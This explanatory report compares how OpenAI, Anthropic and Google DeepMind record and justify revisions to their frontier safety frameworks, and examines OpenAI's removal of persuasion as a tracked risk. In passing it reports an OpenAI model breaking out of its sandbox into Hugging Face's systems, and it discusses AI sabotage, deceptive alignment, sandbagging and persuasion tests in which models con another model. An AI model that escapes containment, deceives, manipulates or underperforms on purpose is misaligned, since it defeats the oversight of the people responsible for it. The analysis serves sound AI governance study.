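# How Frontier AI Developers Document and Justify Changes to Their Threat Models

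## What is a threat model in an AI safety framework, and what does it mean to revise one?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models, called frontier models. The developer names the harms it is watching for, describes how capable a model would have to be for each harm to become a serious possibility, and commits to precautions once a model reaches that level. Most of what can go wrong with AI falls outside these policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

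In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with a published framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first published their frameworks in 2023 and 2024 and have all revised them since.

### Three frameworks and their versions

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The 2025 version divides dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, and Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has not yet given thresholds.

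Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework. The company groups its security and deployment precautions into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, is the set it maintains to keep people with basic technical training from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

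Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

The versions to date are these:

- OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: beta, 18 December 2023; version 2, 15 April 2025.
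- Anthropic, RSP: 1.0, 19 September 2023; 2.0, 15 October 2024; 2.1, 31 March 2025; 2.2, 14 May 2025; 3.0, 24 February 2026; 3.1, 2 April 2026; 3.2, 29 April 2026; 3.3, 26 May 2026; 3.4, 8 July 2026.
- Google DeepMind, FSF: 1.0, 17 May 2024; 2.0, 4 February 2025; 3.0, 22 September 2025; 3.1, 17 April 2026.

OpenAI's short list may soon grow. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds dating largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

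Version numbers don't reliably indicate how significant a revision is. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended only one footnote, but that footnote determined which attackers the company had to be able to stop from stealing its models.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which route, and what an AI model adds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes threat models more briefly as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Separating the actor, route, harm and model's contribution is useful because a developer can be wrong about one of them without being wrong about the rest.

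OpenAI's published High threshold for biological and chemical weapons has all four elements. The actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The route is creating a biological or chemical threat that is already known. The harm is a marked rise in the likelihood and frequency of terror attacks by non-state groups or individuals. The model's contribution is meaningful help beyond what the novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

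Changing one part of a threat model can make the danger look quite different. In its beta framework, OpenAI (2023) rated a model as only Medium risk if it helped existing experts make a known weapon, on the grounds that such people already had the expertise and a reputation to lose. A model that gave similar help to someone who had taken an introductory biology course was rated High. The technology and the weapon are much the same in both cases, so the assumed actor accounts for nearly all of the difference in rating.

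A threat actor is the person, group, state or AI system that the developer assumes will cause the harm, described by skill, money and access. OpenAI plans separately for a malicious user, who exploits a model, and for a misaligned model, which causes severe harm on its own because its behaviour has departed from what its developers intended. Anthropic likewise has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, most plausibly inside AI companies.

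Uplift is the usual term for how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without it. An uplift claim is meaningless without a specified baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as the technology advances.

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk already created by other developers' models, so its baseline moves. A new model might offer large uplift over a 2021 baseline but add almost no marginal risk, because a competitor's model already offers the same help with weaker protections. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the adjustment,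 judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer. A company can therefore weaken its precautions without changing the text of its threat model or threshold.

### From threat to safeguard

The companies use different terms but follow broadly the same process. They use a threat model to set a capability threshold, evaluate their models against that threshold, and use the result to determine which safeguards apply.

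A developer first has to choose which threats to cover. OpenAI's 2025 criteria for a Tracked Category require the harm to be plausible (someone can trace a causal pathway to it), measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to cause in that form with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A threat that fails any of the five criteria never gets a threshold.

The next component is the capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. The first version of its framework used almost the same method (Google DeepMind, 2024). OpenAI has two thresholds. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from existing ways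 of causing severe harm, and Critical means that it creates a new way with no ready precedent.

Evaluation is the step where the developer tries to determine whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and can add what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. The threat model shapes these tests because they are meant to approximate what the assumed adversary could get out of the AI model, so OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind adds "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones, so that a model does not pass a CCL unnoticed between rounds of testing.

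The developer then applies safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, for instance by training it to refuse, monitoring its use or vetting customers. Others protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model at High, and during development as well for one at Critical.

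For example, OpenAI had suspected that a model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. In September 2026, after further evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first to do so, and required stronger safeguards.

Each step depends on the one before it, so an edit near the start can have large effects on later steps. If a developer decides that a certain attacker is not worth worrying about, the tests that simulated that attacker and the protections against it are no longer justified, even though the paragraphs on testing and protection haven't changed.

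### Five kinds of revision

A developer can revise its framework by adding or removing a category of harm, moving a threshold, redefining an actor, judging a scenario less likely or less severe, or changing a safeguard while the threat stays the same.

Adding or removing a category is the most conspicuous of these. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 and demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a Research Category. Google DeepMind, by contrast, listed misaligned AI as a candidate for future inclusion in 2024, and by version 2.0 its framework had added deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system only appears to share its developers' aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). A company that removes a category may still address the harm, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. But the framework no longer sets a threshold for that harm or obliges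 the company to act when a model crosses it.

Changing two or three words can move a threshold. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity if it could, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". The 2025 version instead says "in many hardened real-world critical systems". (Both versions also have an alternative test, concerning novel attacks from start to finish.) "Many" is much easier to satisfy than "all", so the edit made the framework stricter on OpenAI. The company applied the later wording to Astra.

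In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the set of attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing its models under the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, expert employees working for a foreign government. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger it had in mind involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the model's refusals) than from theft, and that few employees could manage the theft anyway. It added that the danger behind its threshold on automated AI research was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft. The argument is coherent, but it depends on a guess about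 what thieves would do with the model, since passing around one stolen copy would also give many people an unguarded model.

Sometimes a developer keeps the written actor and threshold but reassesses how bad the scenario is. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company changed that trigger to a "checkpoint" for further testing because it had come to believe that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3.

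A developer can also change only a safeguard. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for models that reach its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds to what it calls Security Level 2+. This takes a level from a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company's notes on the update listed no change to those three thresholds. The kinds of change still overlap somewhat, since the new measures reflect a view about who might steal a model. On insiders, that view is roughly the opposite of the one Anthropic took eleven months earlier.

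### Why the reason should be on record

Four terms describe how well a developer documents changes to its framework. A change log is a dated list, in the framework or on its web page, of what changed in each version. A redline is a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion since the previous version. The stated rationale is the reason the developer publicly gives for a change, whether or not it cites evidence. An unlogged change is one that a reader can find by comparing two versions but that is missing from the change log. For example, OpenAI went from "all software projects" to "many" critical systems, but none of the twelve entries in its 2025 change log mentions this. OpenAI introduced the list as its key changes and both texts are public, so this is hardly concealment, but a reader who relied on the log would not know that the threshold had changed.

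Developers can have good reasons to revise a threat model. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its thresholds were "speculative" and would need refining, and a company that never changed its account of a fast-moving danger would be more worrying than one that did. But developers also have a stake in the result, because raising a threshold or dismissing an attacker saves them time and money. The edit alone doesn't show whether the company learned something or merely found the old rule inconvenient, so a stated reason is useful because it gives outsiders something to check.

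Anthropic's 2024 revision shows how that check can work and how inconclusive it can be. The first policy required evaluations at least every three months. The company finished one round three days late, as Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates, and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness, and it admitted that some past evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. One may still doubt this explanation, because the extension followed a missed deadline, but it implies that evaluations should improve under the longer interval, which later evaluations can confirm or contradict.

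A recorded reason also helps readers identify which assumption failed after something goes wrong. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed five claims, one or more of which could support an argument that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One was that the model has no means of acting harmfully because the company has confined it to a restricted environment, or sandbox. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

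Changes are much harder to trace in Google DeepMind's log. The first version of its framework had a risk domain called Autonomy, for models able to acquire resources and run copies of themselves, but version 3.1 does not. The log in the current document gives only the dates for versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, so readers cannot tell from it when the company removed Autonomy or why it no longer considered the domain necessary.

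## Where do developers record their changes, and in what form?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each include a change log in the framework document itself, but the logs differ in coverage and detail. Anthropic's covers every version since 2023 and takes up about four pages. Google DeepMind's describes its latest update in about 80 words and gives only dates for the earlier ones. OpenAI's covers a single revision, from the 2023 beta to version 2. Outsiders can also trace edits more easily when a company publishes redlines, keeps old versions available and names the people who approve changes.

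### Anthropic's two logs

Of the three frameworks, only Anthropic's requires the company to keep a change log. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish each new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect and to record "the differences from the prior draft" in the log. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

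The clause doesn't require Anthropic to give a reason for a change or publish a redline, and it requires only the current version to be on the company's website. But Anthropic has promised to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals, online.

Anthropic does more than the clause requires. Its web page on policy updates links to every version since the first, and by late May 2026 the company had posted redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline of 3.0 might not have helped much, because the company rewrote the whole document and a comparison would mark nearly every line. The missing redline for 2.1 is harder to excuse, because that update was limited and a redline would have shown the changes clearly. It added a threshold for help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states and split the threshold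 for automated AI research in two.

The entries in the policy's log vary widely in detail. For version 2.0, Anthropic described eleven changes under separate headings and gave reasons for most of them, but presented them as the most notable changes, not a complete list. For version 3.4, it numbered five changes. One of them reduced the group of employees entitled to read fully unredacted Risk Reports (the public risk assessments that the company now issues every three to six months) from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200. Version 3.0 is the largest revision in the policy's history but has the shortest entry. Its two sentences describe the update as a comprehensive rewrite and link to a blog post for the changes and the reasons for them, so someone with only a saved copy of the policy can't learn from the log what changed.

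In April 2026 Anthropic promised to log future changes both on the web page and in the policy. The two records don't always match. In the policy's entry for version 2.1, the company disclosed that it was dropping a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. The web entry mentions only a new commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company moves to stronger safeguards.

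The two records of version 3.1 also differ. The policy's log lists three changes, while the web page describes only two, leaving out a change to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. In the log, Anthropic conceded that its edit to the automated research threshold involved "some substantive changes", though it didn't regard them as significant overall. On the web page, it described the same edit as a minor clarification, but also quoted the old wording and explained the two ways people could have read it, which is more useful than anything in the log entry.

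When Anthropic released version 2.0, it also used the web page to list four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0. It had run evaluations late, used weak techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy, and run tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the required sixfold safety buffer. The policy's log does not identify any of these as lapses. For instance, its entry on the longer testing interval doesn't mention the missed deadline.

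### Google DeepMind's version list

Google DeepMind lists past updates in a separate section near the end of version 3.1. Three of the six bullet points concern the threats or the precautions against them: the company added a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, merged its exploratory misalignment domain with the one for AI research, and raised the security it recommends for the misuse thresholds. The other three record that it added more detail on risk management, a description of internal governance and a glossary.

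Google DeepMind's list of changes gives almost no reasons for them. The closest is the statement that the higher security level is meant "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats", which gives the purpose of the change but not why the company thought it necessary. The bullet on risk management is the least informative. The risk management process includes the rules for when Google DeepMind must retest an updated model and when it may accept the remaining risk, so "more detail" could mean stricter requirements, looser ones or just a longer explanation.

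Readers can find out what changed by comparing versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, since the list links to the full text of each. Google DeepMind filed these documents under the names of the blog posts that introduced them, and readers can also check those posts for details missing from the list of dates. But outsiders can't tell from the framework who approved any of the changes. The company promises to review the framework at least once a year and to have the result reviewed by "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it doesn't name.

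### OpenAI's appendix, box and announcement

OpenAI recorded its 2025 revision in several places within one document. An appendix called "Change log" lists twelve numbered items. A section near the front gives four general reasons for the update, such as the need for automated tests that can keep pace with more frequent releases. A shaded box in the middle explains the changes to the categories of harm. According to the box, OpenAI split the beta's Model Autonomy category into three: self-improvement, which became a Tracked Category, and long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, which became Research Categories. The appendix names the three new categories but not Model Autonomy, so someone who read only the change log would not learn what had happened to it.

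OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives even less detail. Its six main bullet points cover the new criteria, categories and thresholds. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the areas for research without mentioning that they had been a tracked risk before, so a reader who saw only the announcement could think OpenAI had just added them to its concerns. It also omits the company's decision to give safety drills a lower priority, which is item ten in the appendix.

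The blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the appendix was incomplete and that readers should not rely on it as a change log. That seems right, since the appendix omits an edit to the Critical cybersecurity threshold. Checking the rest of the changes requires the beta itself, but version 2 has no list of earlier versions like Google DeepMind's. OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) as a PDF on its own server, and AGORA, an outside archive of AI laws and policies, also keeps the text.

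Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year, but does not promise to publish its conclusions. No new version had replaced Version 2 by its first anniversary in April 2026. The public record does not show whether the company reviewed it and found it adequate or did not review it at all.

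*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the current rewrite began after Astra approached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. However, OpenAI's September post on Astra still linked to the April 2025 version of the rules.

### A stricter promise for a different document

OpenAI's most specific promise about change records applies to another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. For any material update to the framework, OpenAI has to publish a change log with justifications within 30 days. Anthropic's clause only requires the company to record differences.

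The promise doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It may have an indirect effect, because the governance framework sorts dangerous abilities into tiers, and its upper tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's thresholds almost word for word. If OpenAI rewrites those thresholds and copies the new wording into the governance framework, it should have to explain the change in that framework's log. But OpenAI could instead let the two texts diverge, as it has said they may on definitions of catastrophic risk, and it decides for itself which updates are material.

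For such a procedural document, it is oddly vague about who approves updates. It lists who may propose them, puts the legal department in charge of the process, and requires material updates to go before two boards "for oversight". It is unclear whether either board has to agree.

The table compares the records for each document.

| Document | Log in document | Web log | Redline | Old versions kept | Approver named | Announcement made |
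|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Yes, from 1.0 onward | Yes, dated entries | For 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 (as of May 2026) | Yes, all on one page | Board, consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Blog post for 3.0; web entries for smaller updates |
| Google DeepMind, FSF 3.1 | Six points for 3.1, dates for the rest | Blog posts, no running log | None in the version list | Yes, linked from the document | No, only unnamed "governance bodies" | Blog posts for 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 |
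| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Twelve items on one revision | Summary in the announcement | None with the announcement | Beta issued as a separate PDF, no version list | Chief executive or a designate | Yes, April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Promised for material updates | To be published within 30 days | Not promised | First edition | Unclear | Yes, May 2026 |

### What each form can show

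A company's log entry is quick to read, but it covers only the changes the company chose to mention, in as much detail as it chose to give. The entry for version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy records that Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but gives neither the old threshold nor the new one. The web entry repeats this nearly word for word. The redline shows both thresholds but not the reason for the edit, so a log and a redline are most useful together.

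Where a company publishes no redline, readers need the old version to compare the two themselves. For example, Anthropic wrote in its entry for version 2.0 that it had clarified which actors its ASL-3 security standard covered, but did not say which actors those were. Readers had to open the full policy to learn which actors Anthropic no longer planned to keep out. An archive on a company's website lets readers compare versions, but the company can take it down, which is a good reason for outsiders to keep copies.

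Naming an approver shows who is responsible for a revision, but not whether anyone objected to it. OpenAI's leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, and the framework's rules on updates don't require the company to publish the group's recommendation. A contested change and a unanimous one could therefore look the same in a log.

### Changes outside the framework text

A complete log of changes to a company's framework could still miss a change in its view of a threat, because much of that view is written down elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind each Tracked Category, but the framework includes only a summary of them in a table. Google DeepMind likewise says it has developed specific scenarios for each of its risk domains. Either company could revise this internal work without changing the published threshold, and the revision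 would not appear in the log.

Anthropic has moved some of the detail into public documents instead. Since version 3.0 of its policy, its Risk Reports have had to specify the threat models the company considers, including at least those in the policy, and its criteria for choosing them. Each report must also look back at the previous one and explain noteworthy changes to safeguards, certain decisions to use models internally, and changes to the Roadmap. That list does not include changes to the threat models, so if Anthropic described an attacker differently in two successive reports without changing the policy's wording, its rules would not require it to point out the difference.

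## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying the risks did not meet its criteria for inclusion. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Its wording suggests that the harm was not severe enough. One close reader concluded instead that the harm was too slow or too easy to reverse. Neither reading explains why OpenAI dropped persuasion rather than moving it to the second tier it had just created for risks that fell short of the criteria.

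### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

The beta framework of December 2023 tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each model was rated Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or below. A High score for persuasion could therefore block a release, just as a High score for biological weapons could.

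OpenAI defined the category as the risk of convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. Its main worry was cost. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. The four levels compared a model's output with increasingly powerful kinds of persuasion:

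- **Low:** about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** about as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source. OpenAI compared this to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.
- **High:** as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI thought such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

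OpenAI chose the four categories as the "minimal set of 'tripwires'" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. On this reasoning, persuasion could be included as a step toward a catastrophe even if it wasn't catastrophic by itself. OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) in the persuasion category. Keeping the categories separate also let the company assign specialists to each one and act when a single risk rose. It expected the list to grow as it learned about new risks.

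### How OpenAI's models scored

GPT-4o narrowly reached Medium risk for persuasion. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, researchers compared AI-generated articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers and measured how each affected people's political opinions. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough to cross a threshold OpenAI had registered in advance. GPT-4o scored Low in the other three categories, but a model's overall rating was its highest score in any category, so persuasion alone made it a Medium-risk model.

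The model's voice was less persuasive. OpenAI tested it on more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. OpenAI rated the voice Low.

In early 2025, OpenAI rated three more models Medium for persuasion. According to its *o3 mini system card*, OpenAI used "indicator" evaluations to translate test results into a likely risk level, and its Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the data and decided the rating. The ratings therefore depended partly on the group's judgement.

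The second of the three was deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which OpenAI released in February. OpenAI's *deep research system card* describes a test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. OpenAI collected posts along with persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the posts. Human evaluators graded the replies from 1 to 5, in 3,000 evaluations. The models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, meaning a randomly chosen AI reply had roughly an 80–90% chance of being graded higher than a randomly chosen human one. None scored above the 95th percentile, OpenAI's threshold for performing far better than humans.

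The last was GPT-4.5, released on 27 February. OpenAI (2025) tested its persuasiveness with two games against another AI model, GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the tested model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars, although deep research got more money in total. In MakeMeSay, the tested model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without realising what the word was. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research 24%.

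These tests were a reasonable basis for a Medium rating, but they couldn't show how close a model was to High. Outperforming most commenters on a Reddit forum is much easier than changing a country's politics. The ChangeMyView evaluators also graded how persuasive an argument seemed, not whether it had changed their minds, and tricking GPT-4o may have little to do with tricking a person. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in February, when it said it was reconsidering how to assess real-world persuasion because the risk also depended on how people personalise content, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected on its own platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a test based on a single reply can't capture.

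Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI dropped the category.

### What changed in April 2025

The 2025 framework has three Tracked Categories and five Research Categories. The table shows where each of the original four ended up.

| Category in 2023 | Place in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| CBRN | Biological and Chemical: Tracked Category. Nuclear and Radiological: Research Category |
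| Model autonomy | AI Self-improvement: Tracked Category. Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation: Research Categories |
| Persuasion | None |
| Not a separate category | Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and Undermining Safeguards: Research Categories |

OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement three months earlier, in its card for o3-mini, that it had stepped up monitoring for CBRN and persuasion risks "given their Medium risk levels". The company may have meant only that the framework attached no specific safeguards to a Medium rating. But removing these levels would have made persuasion less visible even if OpenAI had kept the category, because every model so far would have been "not High".

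OpenAI wrote that its framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. As examples of its own contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a body concerned with the provenance of digital content, and its support for state legislation on provenance in Florida and California. Knowing where a fake video came from is useful, but provenance information does much less for someone who knows they are talking to an AI and finds it convincing anyway.

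OpenAI moved the day-to-day work on persuasion to three other places. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Separate rules restrict using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI also monitors its products to investigate misuse and shut down influence operations. None of this was entirely new, since OpenAI had already trained its o-series models to refuse political persuasion tasks and was already investigating influence operations while persuasion was a tracked category. But it gave up testing for persuasion before each release and the commitment to hold a model back if the result was too high.

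Parts of the old persuasion category now fall under other categories. Deception is an example of Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering appears in the definition of Long-range Autonomy. In both cases, the threat actor is an AI model acting on its own. People who use a model to persuade the public, such as propagandists and scammers, no longer appear in any category. OpenAI doesn't mention this distinction in its explanation of the changes.

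### Which criterion does persuasion fail?

OpenAI did not publish an analysis of persuasion against its five criteria, and neither the framework nor the announcement cites any of OpenAI's own persuasion results. By contrast, OpenAI gave a paragraph of specific reasons for its treatment of nuclear weapons. Readers have to apply the criteria themselves to work out why persuasion failed to meet them.

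The first criterion is that a risk must be *plausible*. In 2023, OpenAI itself described, though only in outline, how persuasion could cause severe harm, when it wrote about controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. OpenAI did not claim that no such pathway exists, and it would be odd to claim this given what it had written.

A risk must also be *measurable*, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Persuasion meets this criterion poorly. OpenAI had many tests for it but had admitted that they missed much of what matters in the real world. In the o3-mini card, it also warned that repeated interactions over weeks or months might have effects its evaluations did not capture. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) also considered persuasion difficult to evaluate before release.

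OpenAI's wording suggests that persuasion failed the third criterion, *severe*. A rigged election doesn't meet the framework's bar of mass casualties or enormous economic damage unless violence or economic collapse follows, so much of what worried OpenAI in 2023 now falls outside the framework almost by definition. But the criterion requires only a plausible threat model that would lead to severe harm, even if current models couldn't cause it. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, and it kept tracking both. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could surely do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. If OpenAI thought persuasion failed on severity, it must have doubted that AI would ever become that persuasive, or decided to ignore the Critical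 level for persuasion it had written sixteen months before.

Persuasion probably passes the *net new* test, even though propaganda existed long before 2021. OpenAI specified that an outcome can be new because of its scale, threat actor or cost, and it had warned in the beta about persuasion at almost no cost.

The last criterion is that the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find no other technical ground for excluding persuasion. He noted that Meta had proposed this requirement first, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. Changing a population's opinions usually takes time, and people can change their minds back. The small effects that OpenAI measured a week after its GPT-4o voice experiment are consistent with this, though OpenAI did not cite them and they came from a model it considered barely persuasive.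 Mowshowitz granted that it makes sense to leave out harms that society can deal with after they start, but objected that persuasion may not be one of them, because people who have been successfully persuaded may no longer want to undo the damage.

On the published evidence, persuasion most clearly fails the measurability criterion, but that is a poor reason to drop it. OpenAI created Research Categories partly for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. For each one, it promises to develop the threat model, improve the tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. A capability needs only the potential to "cause or contribute to severe harm" to qualify. OpenAI made autonomous replication a Research Category because the threat models were immature. It could have included persuasion for a similar reason, and it did not explain why it hadn't.

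### The arguments for and against the change

Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the change in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, explaining that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks. "This is not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI," she added. Her argument has some merit, because a framework that covers everything could lead a company to treat a misleading advertisement and a pandemic as the same sort of problem.

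The anonymous researcher, who did not work for OpenAI, thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because he considered the risk more amorphous and ambivalent than that of a chemical or biological attack. Persuasion also has beneficial uses that a nerve agent lacks. Goldman and Kahn pointed to research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

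OpenAI could have made another argument from its own tests when it announced the change. In February, it observed that deep research wrote impressive arguments but was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion, and that a propagandist would probably prefer a cheaper and faster model. If that is right, the danger depends heavily on price, speed and distribution, so a capability threshold is an awkward way to control it, and monitoring how people use a model might catch more misuse.

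Monitoring starts only after release and is of little use against someone who has stolen a model and runs it on their own computers. The old threshold restricted OpenAI itself, whereas a rule against political lobbying restricts its customers. thezvi accepted that the company and society at large could handle Medium-level risks elsewhere but thought this made no sense for the higher levels. He argued that society could not cope with a model able to convince almost anyone of almost anything, and that one of the first things such a model could convince people of is that it lacks this ability. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the 2023 framework, especially since the other companies' frameworks lacked it.

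Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, was more cautious than some of Goldman and Kahn's other interviewees. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators or fold it into its existing rules on model development and use, and said it was not yet clear how this would work in politics. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and two other institutes, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be extremely dangerous for children, people with little understanding of AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. The 2025 framework defines harm by total deaths and dollars, so it has no obvious place for a danger that is serious for some groups and mild for everyone else.

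Other critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies deprioritised risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The persuasion ratings had risen to Medium, but nothing OpenAI published shows that any model was near High, so the ratings alone don't establish that OpenAI was avoiding an imminent obligation.

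Persuasion was not the only harm outside the framework. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), version 2 gives low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 risk categories in an MIT repository. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a step similar to OpenAI's in the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

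### Since the change

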